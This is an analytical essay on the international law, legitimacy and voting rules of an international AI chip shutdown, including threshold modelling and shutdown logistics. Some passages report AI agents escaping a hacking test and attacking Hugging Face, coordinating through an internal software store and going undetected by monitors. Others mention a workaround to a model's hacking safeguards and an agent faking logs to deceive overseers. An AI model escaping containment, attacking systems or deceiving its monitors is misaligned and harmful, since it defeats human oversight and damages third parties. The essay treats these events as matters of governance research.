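Suppose the two doubting governments in the four-country case never joined a treaty, and the two convinced governments can remotely disable the chips in the doubting countries. Existing law would still apply, since most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies, as an article in Just Security explains. The best-known obstacle is the rule against intervention. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system. A remote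 shutdown would probably be unlawful intervention, because it takes the decision away from the state where the chips are located. If that state had accepted halts by treaty, the matter would no longer be entirely its own to decide.

Many governments also recognize a separate duty to respect sovereignty, which can apply without coercion. Tsvetelina van Benthem examines this duty in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), using the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under the manual, a state breaches the duty by infringing another state's territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government. Van Benthem notes that Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and that such designations may affect how the duty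 applies. A host could therefore strengthen its legal case by designating its data centers as critical infrastructure before any emergency.

A state that breaks one of these rules can still have a lawful excuse. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the accepted excuses in 2001.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. It must be proportionate, involve no force, and be reversible as far as possible. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. A shutdown that lasts a few hours and harms no equipment could meet these conditions.

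The host must have broken the law, but a state is not automatically responsible for what a company's software does. Van Benthem lists several incidents from 2026 in which a private company's AI agents attacked outsiders. OpenAI's agents compromised the AI company Hugging Face and hijacked a German website, and one hacked an Australian government website.

The International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate another state's rights. Once the two doubting governments had seen the company's logs, the victims could argue that those governments knew. But governments disagree about how far this duty applies online, and a government that honestly found the logs unconvincing would have a good defense. They also disagree about whether a state that has not been harmed may take countermeasures on behalf of one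 that has. Estonia said in 2019 that it may, while France took the opposite view. Most members of a twenty-state council would not have been harmed, so their right to take countermeasures would be uncertain.

Under the rule of necessity, a state may break an obligation to a host that has done nothing wrong if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and a state can't plead necessity if it helped cause the danger. In 1967, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that was leaking oil outside British waters, after other attempts to limit the spill had failed. No government protested, and the commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. Hungary also pleaded necessity, citing environmental dangers, after it abandoned a joint dam project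 with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were not certain and imminent enough and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

Necessity might therefore excuse disabling forty infected machines if the host had refused to act and blocking their network traffic had failed. It would hardly ever excuse shutting down a whole country's chips, because that would damage the host's hospitals and banks. A government whose poor oversight had let the agent escape might not be able to invoke necessity. A state that did invoke it successfully might still owe compensation. Because a court would judge each case afterwards, necessity could not serve as standing permission for an international halt.

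### Legality and legitimacy

A halt can be lawful or legitimate without being both. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Security Council approval, an independent commission called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule, meaning that it is justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that those subject to its rules have a reason to comply even when they disagree with a particular rule. They distinguish legitimacy from people's belief in it, which can be mistaken.

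They give several reasons why state consent alone can't establish a right to rule. A government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Even in a democracy, voters have little control over what distant officials do with delegated power, and those officials' decisions also affect foreigners who never voted.

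Buchanan and Keohane propose a more demanding standard. An institution should have the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, perhaps through periodic reaffirmation of the treaty. It should not persist in serious injustice, should do more good than the feasible alternatives, and should follow its own procedures and stated goals. It should also give outsiders enough information to judge it and let them challenge who answers to whom. An institution can meet these conditions to different degrees, and a poor score on one doesn't always disqualify it.

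The table applies three of these conditions to the four international rules.

| Rule | Ongoing consent by democratic states | Benefit compared with national halts | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power veto | Weak for democracies without a seat, which must obey orders they can't block | Small if the great powers disagree | A government that blocks a halt owes nobody an explanation |
| Majority or weighted vote | Stronger if parliaments reaffirm the treaty regularly | Large only if outvoted hosts obey | Each government answers to its own voters, who may not be the people affected |
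| Automatic trigger | Strong at first, because parliaments can read the exact condition, but weaker as experts revise it | Large if the trigger matches the danger | Nobody casts the deciding vote, so the panel that certifies or revises the trigger must explain itself |
| Executive that acts first | Covers only a broad power, so it needs frequent renewal | Large if the official is quick and usually right | One person is answerable, provided that person must publish reasons |

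The veto does worst by this standard. Buchanan and Keohane later assessed the Security Council and criticized its secret negotiations, its lack of judicial review, and the lack of any real penalty for irresponsible vetoes. They still found the Council legitimate, partly because research shows that UN peacekeeping works. But they denied that it had an exclusive right to decide, because it had so often failed to stop mass killing. By the same reasoning, a chip council with a veto could be legitimate when it ordered a halt, but if it repeatedly failed to act, other states would be entitled to build a better institution.

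Triggers and executives can each make a halt more legitimate than a veto can, but under different conditions. A trigger makes the original consent more informed, whereas an official can explain a decision that no parliament foresaw. The legitimacy of majority voting depends more on the specific rules. A council that elected its members, published its evidence and required host states' support would be much more legitimate than one in which six governments could stop everyone's chips for secret reasons.

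The standard also gives special weight to consent by democracies. This is awkward for AI chips, because China's refusal would count for less than Japan's even though China has far more AI computing power than most democracies. Buchanan and Keohane saw a similar problem with proposals for a coalition of democracies that could authorize force. Chinese participants at meetings in 2007 objected vehemently, and Buchanan and Keohane concluded that hostility from China and Russia could make such a coalition ineffective or dangerous. A chip council needs the major host states to believe it is legitimate, whatever their form of government.

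### The 2004 proposal on preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane developed their ideas about accountability in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published the year after the invasion of Iraq. They define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They argue it can be justified only within an institution whose rules protect weak countries from unjustified attack without making necessary action impossible. Both the states proposing force and the states rejecting it would have to answer for their positions.

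Their 2011 paper repeats the main accountability provisions. Before any intervention, the states discuss all options, including peaceful ones, and doubters can question those who want to intervene. The intervening states also commit in advance to an investigation. Afterwards, an independent body gets free access to the country and reports on the intervention's effects, whether the original evidence was credible, and whether the intervening states did what they had said they would.

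Steven Lee disputed their case for preventive war in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). A chip halt is easier to justify than a war because it is not meant to destroy anything and the members can reverse it, although a badly planned halt could still kill hospital patients. A halt on training comes closest to preventive force because the model has not yet harmed anyone, whereas an order against an escaped agent responds to harm already under way.

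The advance commitment to an investigation can be applied to a halt almost unchanged. Governments that propose a halt should agree beforehand to open their evidence to investigators, and the host should agree to preserve its logs and give the investigators access. Holding governments accountable for refusal is just as useful, because a government that blocked a halt would have to explain itself if the agent later caused a disaster. If great powers had a veto, this accountability would supply some of the pressure that the Security Council lacks.

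Questioning before a halt would have to be much shorter. Governments can debate an invasion for months, but an escaped agent would keep spreading during the debate. For a short emergency halt, the council could ask most of the questions after the halt begins, before voting on whether to extend it.

Judging the outcome would also be harder. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could test the main claim behind the war by searching the country, and they found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Such a clear test would rarely be possible after a halt, but investigators could still check whether the logs were genuine, whether copies existed on the machines, and whether the members had ignored a narrower option. They should judge a government's conduct by what it knew at the time, so that an honest mistake doesn't count as bad faith.

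### Kadi and the right to a hearing

In October 2001, a Security Council committee blacklisted Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman it linked to al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets, as the Council required. Neither body told him what the evidence was or offered him a hearing.

On September 3, 2008, the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure as it applied to Kadi because it violated his rights to a defense, to effective review by a court, and to property. The judges held that EU courts must fully review EU laws against fundamental rights, even when those laws carry out a binding UN decision. They did not review the Security Council's resolution itself.

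The court accepted that authorities could not warn someone before freezing their money, because the person might move it, but it required them to give their reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of reasons and kept the freeze, and a lower EU court annulled that decision in 2010. The UN committee removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

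A chip halt would face the same risk, because it usually depends on host governments to carry it out. If an operator could not appeal to an international body, a court in the host state might suspend the national order while the agent was still spreading. The court could do so even if a treaty required the host to obey, and the host would then be in breach without its government having chosen to be. A fair review is therefore in the council's own interest.

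The ruling suggests that that review would not require a hearing before an emergency halt, since an operator might leak the plan or an agent might detect it, but that operators should receive the reasons within hours. It also suggests that companies and hospitals should be able to bring a case themselves, because a host government that voted for the halt may not want to challenge it. If the evidence is secret, a security-cleared lawyer could examine it for them.

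Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first victory, so an ordinary court would be too slow to help during a 72-hour halt. A judge on call could check within a day whether the order was within the council's powers and no broader than the evidence supported. A full inquiry could follow over several months. The judge should be able to narrow an order or suspend it after a delay, much as the European court did, so that infected machines aren't switched back on because of a legal error.

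The reviewers also need power over the result. The Security Council created an ombudsperson for its blacklist in December 2009, but at first the ombudsperson had no decisive say. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. A chip treaty could apply the same rule to long halts, with the wait cut from 60 days to two or three days.

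### What international lawyers said in 2026

In September 2026, Harold Koh, a Yale professor who was the US State Department's top lawyer from 2009 to 2013, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent (Koh and Walton 2026). Their article supports negotiating before an emergency. But if governments sign a treaty in haste, parliaments have less time to understand what they are promising, which weakens their consent.

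Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that rules can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, a host state could rely less on trust because it could check that its rivals were also obeying. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law-journal article from May, is more cautious and asks whether international law should govern AI, even if some form of international governance is desirable.

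Van Benthem noted that a state's defensive AI might interfere with another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, and that it is unclear whether the duties that protect sovereignty require intent. The same question would arise if, during an automated halt, a faulty monitoring system disabled chips in a country outside the treaty.

Lawyers may be able to clarify some of this before governments do. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group that has published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 leading signatories. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to take up AI. Koh says the group began because official efforts to develop such rules were "all stalemated." A statement on remote shutdowns would not bind any government, but it could set out when necessity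 applies and whether states that have not been harmed may take countermeasures.

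## How speed and voting thresholds trade missed halts against mistaken ones

A government deciding whether to consent in advance to a rule would want to know how often the rule would stop its chips unnecessarily and how often it would leave a dangerous system running. Both rates depend heavily on how many votes a halt needs, and a small model shows how much.

### Fifteen independent votes

Suppose a council has fifteen members who each judge the evidence separately. Each member votes for a halt with probability 0.8 in a real emergency and 0.1 in a false alarm. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the results are useful mainly for comparing rules.

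If p is the probability that one member votes yes, the chance of getting at least k yes votes is

P(halt) = Σ C(15, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 15.

C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of fifteen. Setting p to 0.8 gives the share of real emergencies in which the council acts, and setting it to 0.1 gives the share of false alarms in which it halts by mistake.

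| Votes needed for a halt | Real emergencies halted | False alarms halted |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 99.999% | 1.3%, or 1 in 79 |
| Eight | 99.6% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Ten | 94% | 1 in 5 million |
| Twelve | 65% | Almost none |
| All fifteen | 3.5% | Almost none |
| Eight, including five members with vetoes | 33% | 1 in 1.4 million |

Unanimity does badly because fifteen members who each have an independent 80% chance of recognizing an emergency will all recognize it only 3.5% of the time. For a unanimous council to succeed in 90% of emergencies, each member would have to recognize 99.3% of them.

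If all five permanent members must vote yes, the body will authorize a halt in at most 33% of real emergencies (0.8⁵), even if the other ten members always vote yes. Under the Security Council's practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so if unconvinced permanent members abstained half the time instead of voting no, the limit would rise to 59% (0.9⁵). A council of two that decides by consensus, as in MIRI's later draft, would act in 64% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. In these calculations, members miss emergencies only because they misread the evidence, not because they are protecting their own companies.

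### How much each vote is worth as evidence

A yes vote is eight times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm (0.8 ÷ 0.1). A no vote is 4.5 times as likely in a false alarm (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If k members vote yes and the rest vote no, the result is

L = 8ᵏ ÷ 4.5¹⁵⁻ᵏ

times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm. With seven yes votes, L is about 12, and each additional yes vote multiplies it by 36.

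The strength of evidence needed for a halt depends on how common false alarms are and how much harm each error does. Suppose there are N false alarms for every real emergency, a missed halt does harm M, and a mistaken halt does harm C. The council should halt when L × M is greater than N × C, where L is how many times more likely the evidence is in a real emergency than in a false alarm. If N is 1,000 and the two errors are equally harmful, a halt should need nine votes. It should need seven if a missed halt is 100 times as harmful as a mistaken one, and six if it is 10,000 times as harmful. So people who disagree enormously about the danger from AI could still agree on a threshold to within a few votes.

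A threshold of five votes out of fifteen, close to the 30% trigger in the deterrence proposal, is harder to justify on this basis. Five yes votes and ten no votes are about 100 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real emergency. With 1,000 false alarms for each real emergency, ordering a halt on that vote makes sense only if a missed halt is more than about 104,000 times as harmful as a mistaken one. At this threshold, the council would also order almost thirteen mistaken halts for every necessary one.

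A better argument for a low threshold is that some members may not have voted yet. Five yes votes are strong evidence for a halt if only six governments have replied, but not if every member has.

### When members share evidence, allies or motives

Governments rarely judge an incident independently, so the table relaxes that assumption in several ways.

| How the members vote | Five votes: real emergencies halted | Five votes: false alarms halted | Eight votes: real emergencies halted | Eight votes: false alarms halted |
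|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.999% | 1.3% | 99.6% | 0.003% |
| All follow one report in a fifth of cases | 96% | 3.0% | 96% | 2.0% |
| In three blocs of five | 99% | 27% | 90% | 2.8% |
| Three members always vote yes | Almost 100% | 34% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Three members always vote no | 99.9% | 0.4% | 93% | Almost none |

In the second row, all fifteen members copy a single intelligence report in one case out of five, and that report is only as reliable as one member's judgment. At a threshold of eight votes, mistaken halts rise from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 50. Raising the threshold can't bring them below 1 in 50, because a misleading report convinces all fifteen members at once. Adding a second source of evidence would therefore reduce mistaken halts more than requiring a ninth vote.

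Bloc voting is most harmful when the threshold is low. If each bloc of five votes as one, a five-vote rule lets any bloc order a halt alone, and the council stops chips in more than a quarter of false alarms. Members who would gain from a rival's halt have a similar effect. If three members vote yes whatever the evidence, only two of the other twelve have to vote yes by mistake for the council to order a mistaken halt.

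Members may also vote strategically. In 1998, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a unanimity rule can make jurors more likely to convict an innocent defendant. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may reason that the others have probably seen something convincing and vote to convict too. Unanimous councils might therefore miss fewer emergencies than the model suggests, but also order more mistaken halts. This applies only to governments that want the right answer, since a government that wants to protect its data centers will vote no anyway.

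### The costs of deciding and of being outvoted

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how to choose a voting threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). (This Buchanan was an economist, not the philosopher who wrote with Keohane.) They asked what rule a person would choose before knowing which decisions were coming. Requiring more votes lowers the person's risk of being harmed by others' decisions, and requiring unanimity removes that risk. But decisions then take more time and bargaining, especially when the last few members can hold out for concessions. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the burden of reaching a decision, and it need not be a simple majority.

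A chip halt does more harm to outvoted members the longer it lasts. Slow decisions do the most harm at the start, when an escaped agent may be spreading. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning therefore supports a low voting threshold for a short halt and a higher one for a long halt.

But their account treats harm from collective action differently from harm that continues because a group does nothing. The political scientist Douglas Rae pointed out in 1969 that a person can lose when a group adopts something they oppose or when it rejects something they want. If both losses count equally and members are as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, majority rule minimizes a member's chance of losing. A country next to a dangerous data center has as much reason to fear that a halt will be blocked as the host country has to fear that one will be imposed.

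In papers from 1986 and 1988, Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same choice by comparing organizations whose members make mistakes when deciding which projects to accept. In what they called a hierarchy, every reviewer has to approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Committees fall in between because they require some number of approvals.

With two reviewers as reliable as the council members above, a hierarchy would approve 64% of necessary halts and 1% of unnecessary ones, while a polyarchy would approve 96% and 19%. Which is better depends on how many of the proposed halts are necessary and how much harm each kind of error does. A hierarchy also saves work, because the second reviewer looks only at what the first has passed. An inspectorate could greatly reduce the council's work this way, but the council would never vote on a real emergency that the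 inspectorate had rejected.

### How fast the Hugging Face attack moved

An alarm failed to get past its first reviewer before the best-documented AI incident of 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when agents running on them broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report.

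The agents regained internet access on July 8. At 16:07 UTC on July 11, one of them ran its first command on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator access to several of the company's computer clusters. The attack was well under way before a council with the chemical weapons convention's 12-hour deadline could have finished voting, even if someone had alerted it immediately.

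OpenAI could not have raised an immediate alarm about its models' attack on Hugging Face, because it didn't learn of the breach until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face noticed sooner, when its anomaly-detection system, which used language models to sort through security data, flagged the intrusion (Hugging Face, 2026, *Security incident disclosure*). Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

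The main dates were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all work using that family of models has stopped |
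| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version of the model |

The decision on June 27 was a missed halt within one company. The people who saw the warning didn't think it serious enough to stop a test, so a faster vote would not have helped. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it comes from tests in which its engineers already knew what to look for.

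The new default disrupts little at OpenAI because the pause affects one experiment. A council that applied the same default to whole countries would stop hospitals and banks whenever inspectors needed more than half an hour to explain a strange log.

### What a mistaken halt would cost

The closest thing to a test of this drawback is the U.S. order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and disabled the models that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Anthropic later wrote that the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26, two weeks after the shutdown.

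Whether the order was a mistake is disputed. Officials told Anthropic that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what the government feared. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the source of the warning had interests too. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the weakness and took it to the White House.

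FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated how the order affected Anthropic's value. In its pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would have been worth about $627 billion after 90 days with the ban in place and about $720 billion once the ban ended. FutureSearch judged that the reversal undid roughly half to three-quarters of the damage in such scenarios. A mistaken halt can therefore cause losses that remain after the chips restart, although these figures measure investors' potential losses and not users' losses.

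A chip halt would affect far more services than two models did. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gives some idea of the effects. On July 19, 2024, it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some companies took days to recover. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

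The rental price of AI chips gives a low estimate of what a halt would cost. If the world has 30 million AI chips that rent for $2 an hour each, switching them all off costs $1.4 billion a day, or $4.3 billion over 72 hours. The estimate is low because the services that run on the chips are worth more than the rent, and because it leaves out any deaths the halt causes in hospitals.

### A short halt first, and more votes to extend it

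To add delay to the model, suppose that twelve of the fifteen members would vote for a halt in a real emergency, and that their replies arrive at random over 48 hours. On average, the fifth yes vote arrives after about 18 hours and the eighth after about 30. If an escaped agent starts with ten copies and doubles every six hours, it has about 84 copies at the fifth vote and 303 at the eighth. Requiring five votes instead of eight therefore saves about eleven hours and leaves far fewer copies to find.

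A two-stage rule would use the low threshold only for a short halt. Suppose five votes start a three-day halt and eight votes extend it to thirty days. The next table compares this rule with two single-threshold rules. It assumes that there are 100 false alarms for each real emergency and that members vote independently, and it measures mistaken halts by the number of days that chips are off worldwide.

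| Rule | Days lost to mistaken halts per real emergency | Real emergencies missed or released early | Average wait for the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes for thirty days | 38 | 0.001% | 18 hours |
| Eight votes for thirty days | 0.1 | 0.4% | 30 hours |
| Five votes for three days, eight to extend | 3.9 | 0.4% | 18 hours |

The two-stage rule beats the eight-vote rule if acting eleven hours sooner is worth more than 3.8 days of a worldwide halt, or about $5.5 billion at the rental price. That could easily be true for an agent spreading through hospitals and power companies, but rarely for a training run with two months left, because little changes in eleven hours. Drafters could reasonably use the two-stage rule for escaped agents and the eight-vote rule for most training runs.

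The two-stage rule costs less than the five-vote rule unless releasing a dangerous system early would cost more than about 8,100 days of halt, or roughly $12 trillion. People who expect AI to cause human extinction would put the cost far higher, and on these numbers they should want the full thirty days from the start.

Better evidence at the second vote largely removes this disagreement. Suppose inspectors examine the machines during the three days, and each member then votes to extend with probability 0.95 in a real emergency and 0.02 in a false alarm. An extension that needs ten votes then fails in only about 1 in 19,000 real emergencies, compared with 6% if the inspectors learn nothing, and one that needs eight votes fails even less often. A two-stage rule is therefore much more useful if the host has promised access to its logs and machines. It could still go wrong if the agent's copies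 stay hidden while the chips are off, because inspectors would find nothing and members could mistake a real emergency for a false alarm.

Frequent false alarms or self-interested voting can ruin the first stage. With 1,000 false alarms for each real emergency, the eleven hours would have to be worth 38 days of halt instead of 3.8. An inspectorate that rejected nine out of ten false alarms would bring that figure back down, but it would also cause some delay and reject some real emergencies. If three members always voted yes because they wanted rivals to stop, a five-vote first stage would halt chips in 34% of false alarms. Raising the first threshold to seven votes would reduce that to 2.6%.

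A capable agent might also deceive the members. If false logs lowered each member's chance of voting yes in a real emergency from 0.8 to 0.5, an eight-vote rule would authorize a halt only half the time, but a five-vote rule would still do so 94% of the time. A low threshold therefore protects better against an adversary that hides a real danger, but it also makes it easier for an adversary to cause a mistaken halt by faking one.

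### When carrying out the order takes longer than the vote

These comparisons assume that chips stop as soon as the council has the votes, but in the United States they might not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap, 2026) notes that getting a court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

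Colgan and colleagues order the possible responses from mildest to most drastic. The first are monitoring and voluntary steps, such as disconnecting the system from the network and revoking its passwords. Next come shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, and forcing internet companies to disconnect it. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise step. It also may not work, since backup power kept data centers running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

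The right building can also be hard to find. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an escaped agent could use smaller and less visible sites than the one where it was trained. The paper concentrates on a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. It also covers only American law, and another host state may have faster procedures.

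Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. But they also say the gentler steps might fail if people can't agree quickly enough that humans have lost control.

How much a faster vote helps depends on how long the order takes to carry out. If a court took a week to approve the shutdown, the agent's ten copies would become 2.7 billion at the same growth rate, so the agent would run out of usable chips long before the week ended. Voting eleven hours sooner would then make no difference. If operators could cut the connection within an hour of the vote, voting eleven hours sooner would leave the agent with less than a third as many copies.

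The incidents of 2026 suggest that the delay could vary widely. Anthropic, which controlled access to its own models, disabled them within hours. No court or foreign government was obstructing OpenAI as it tried to shut down one family of models in its own systems, but it still found another version ten days after the alert. An international halt would have to reach operators who may not know what their customers are running. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer in a kill switch system." Host states would also need to rehearse a shutdown with their data center operators.
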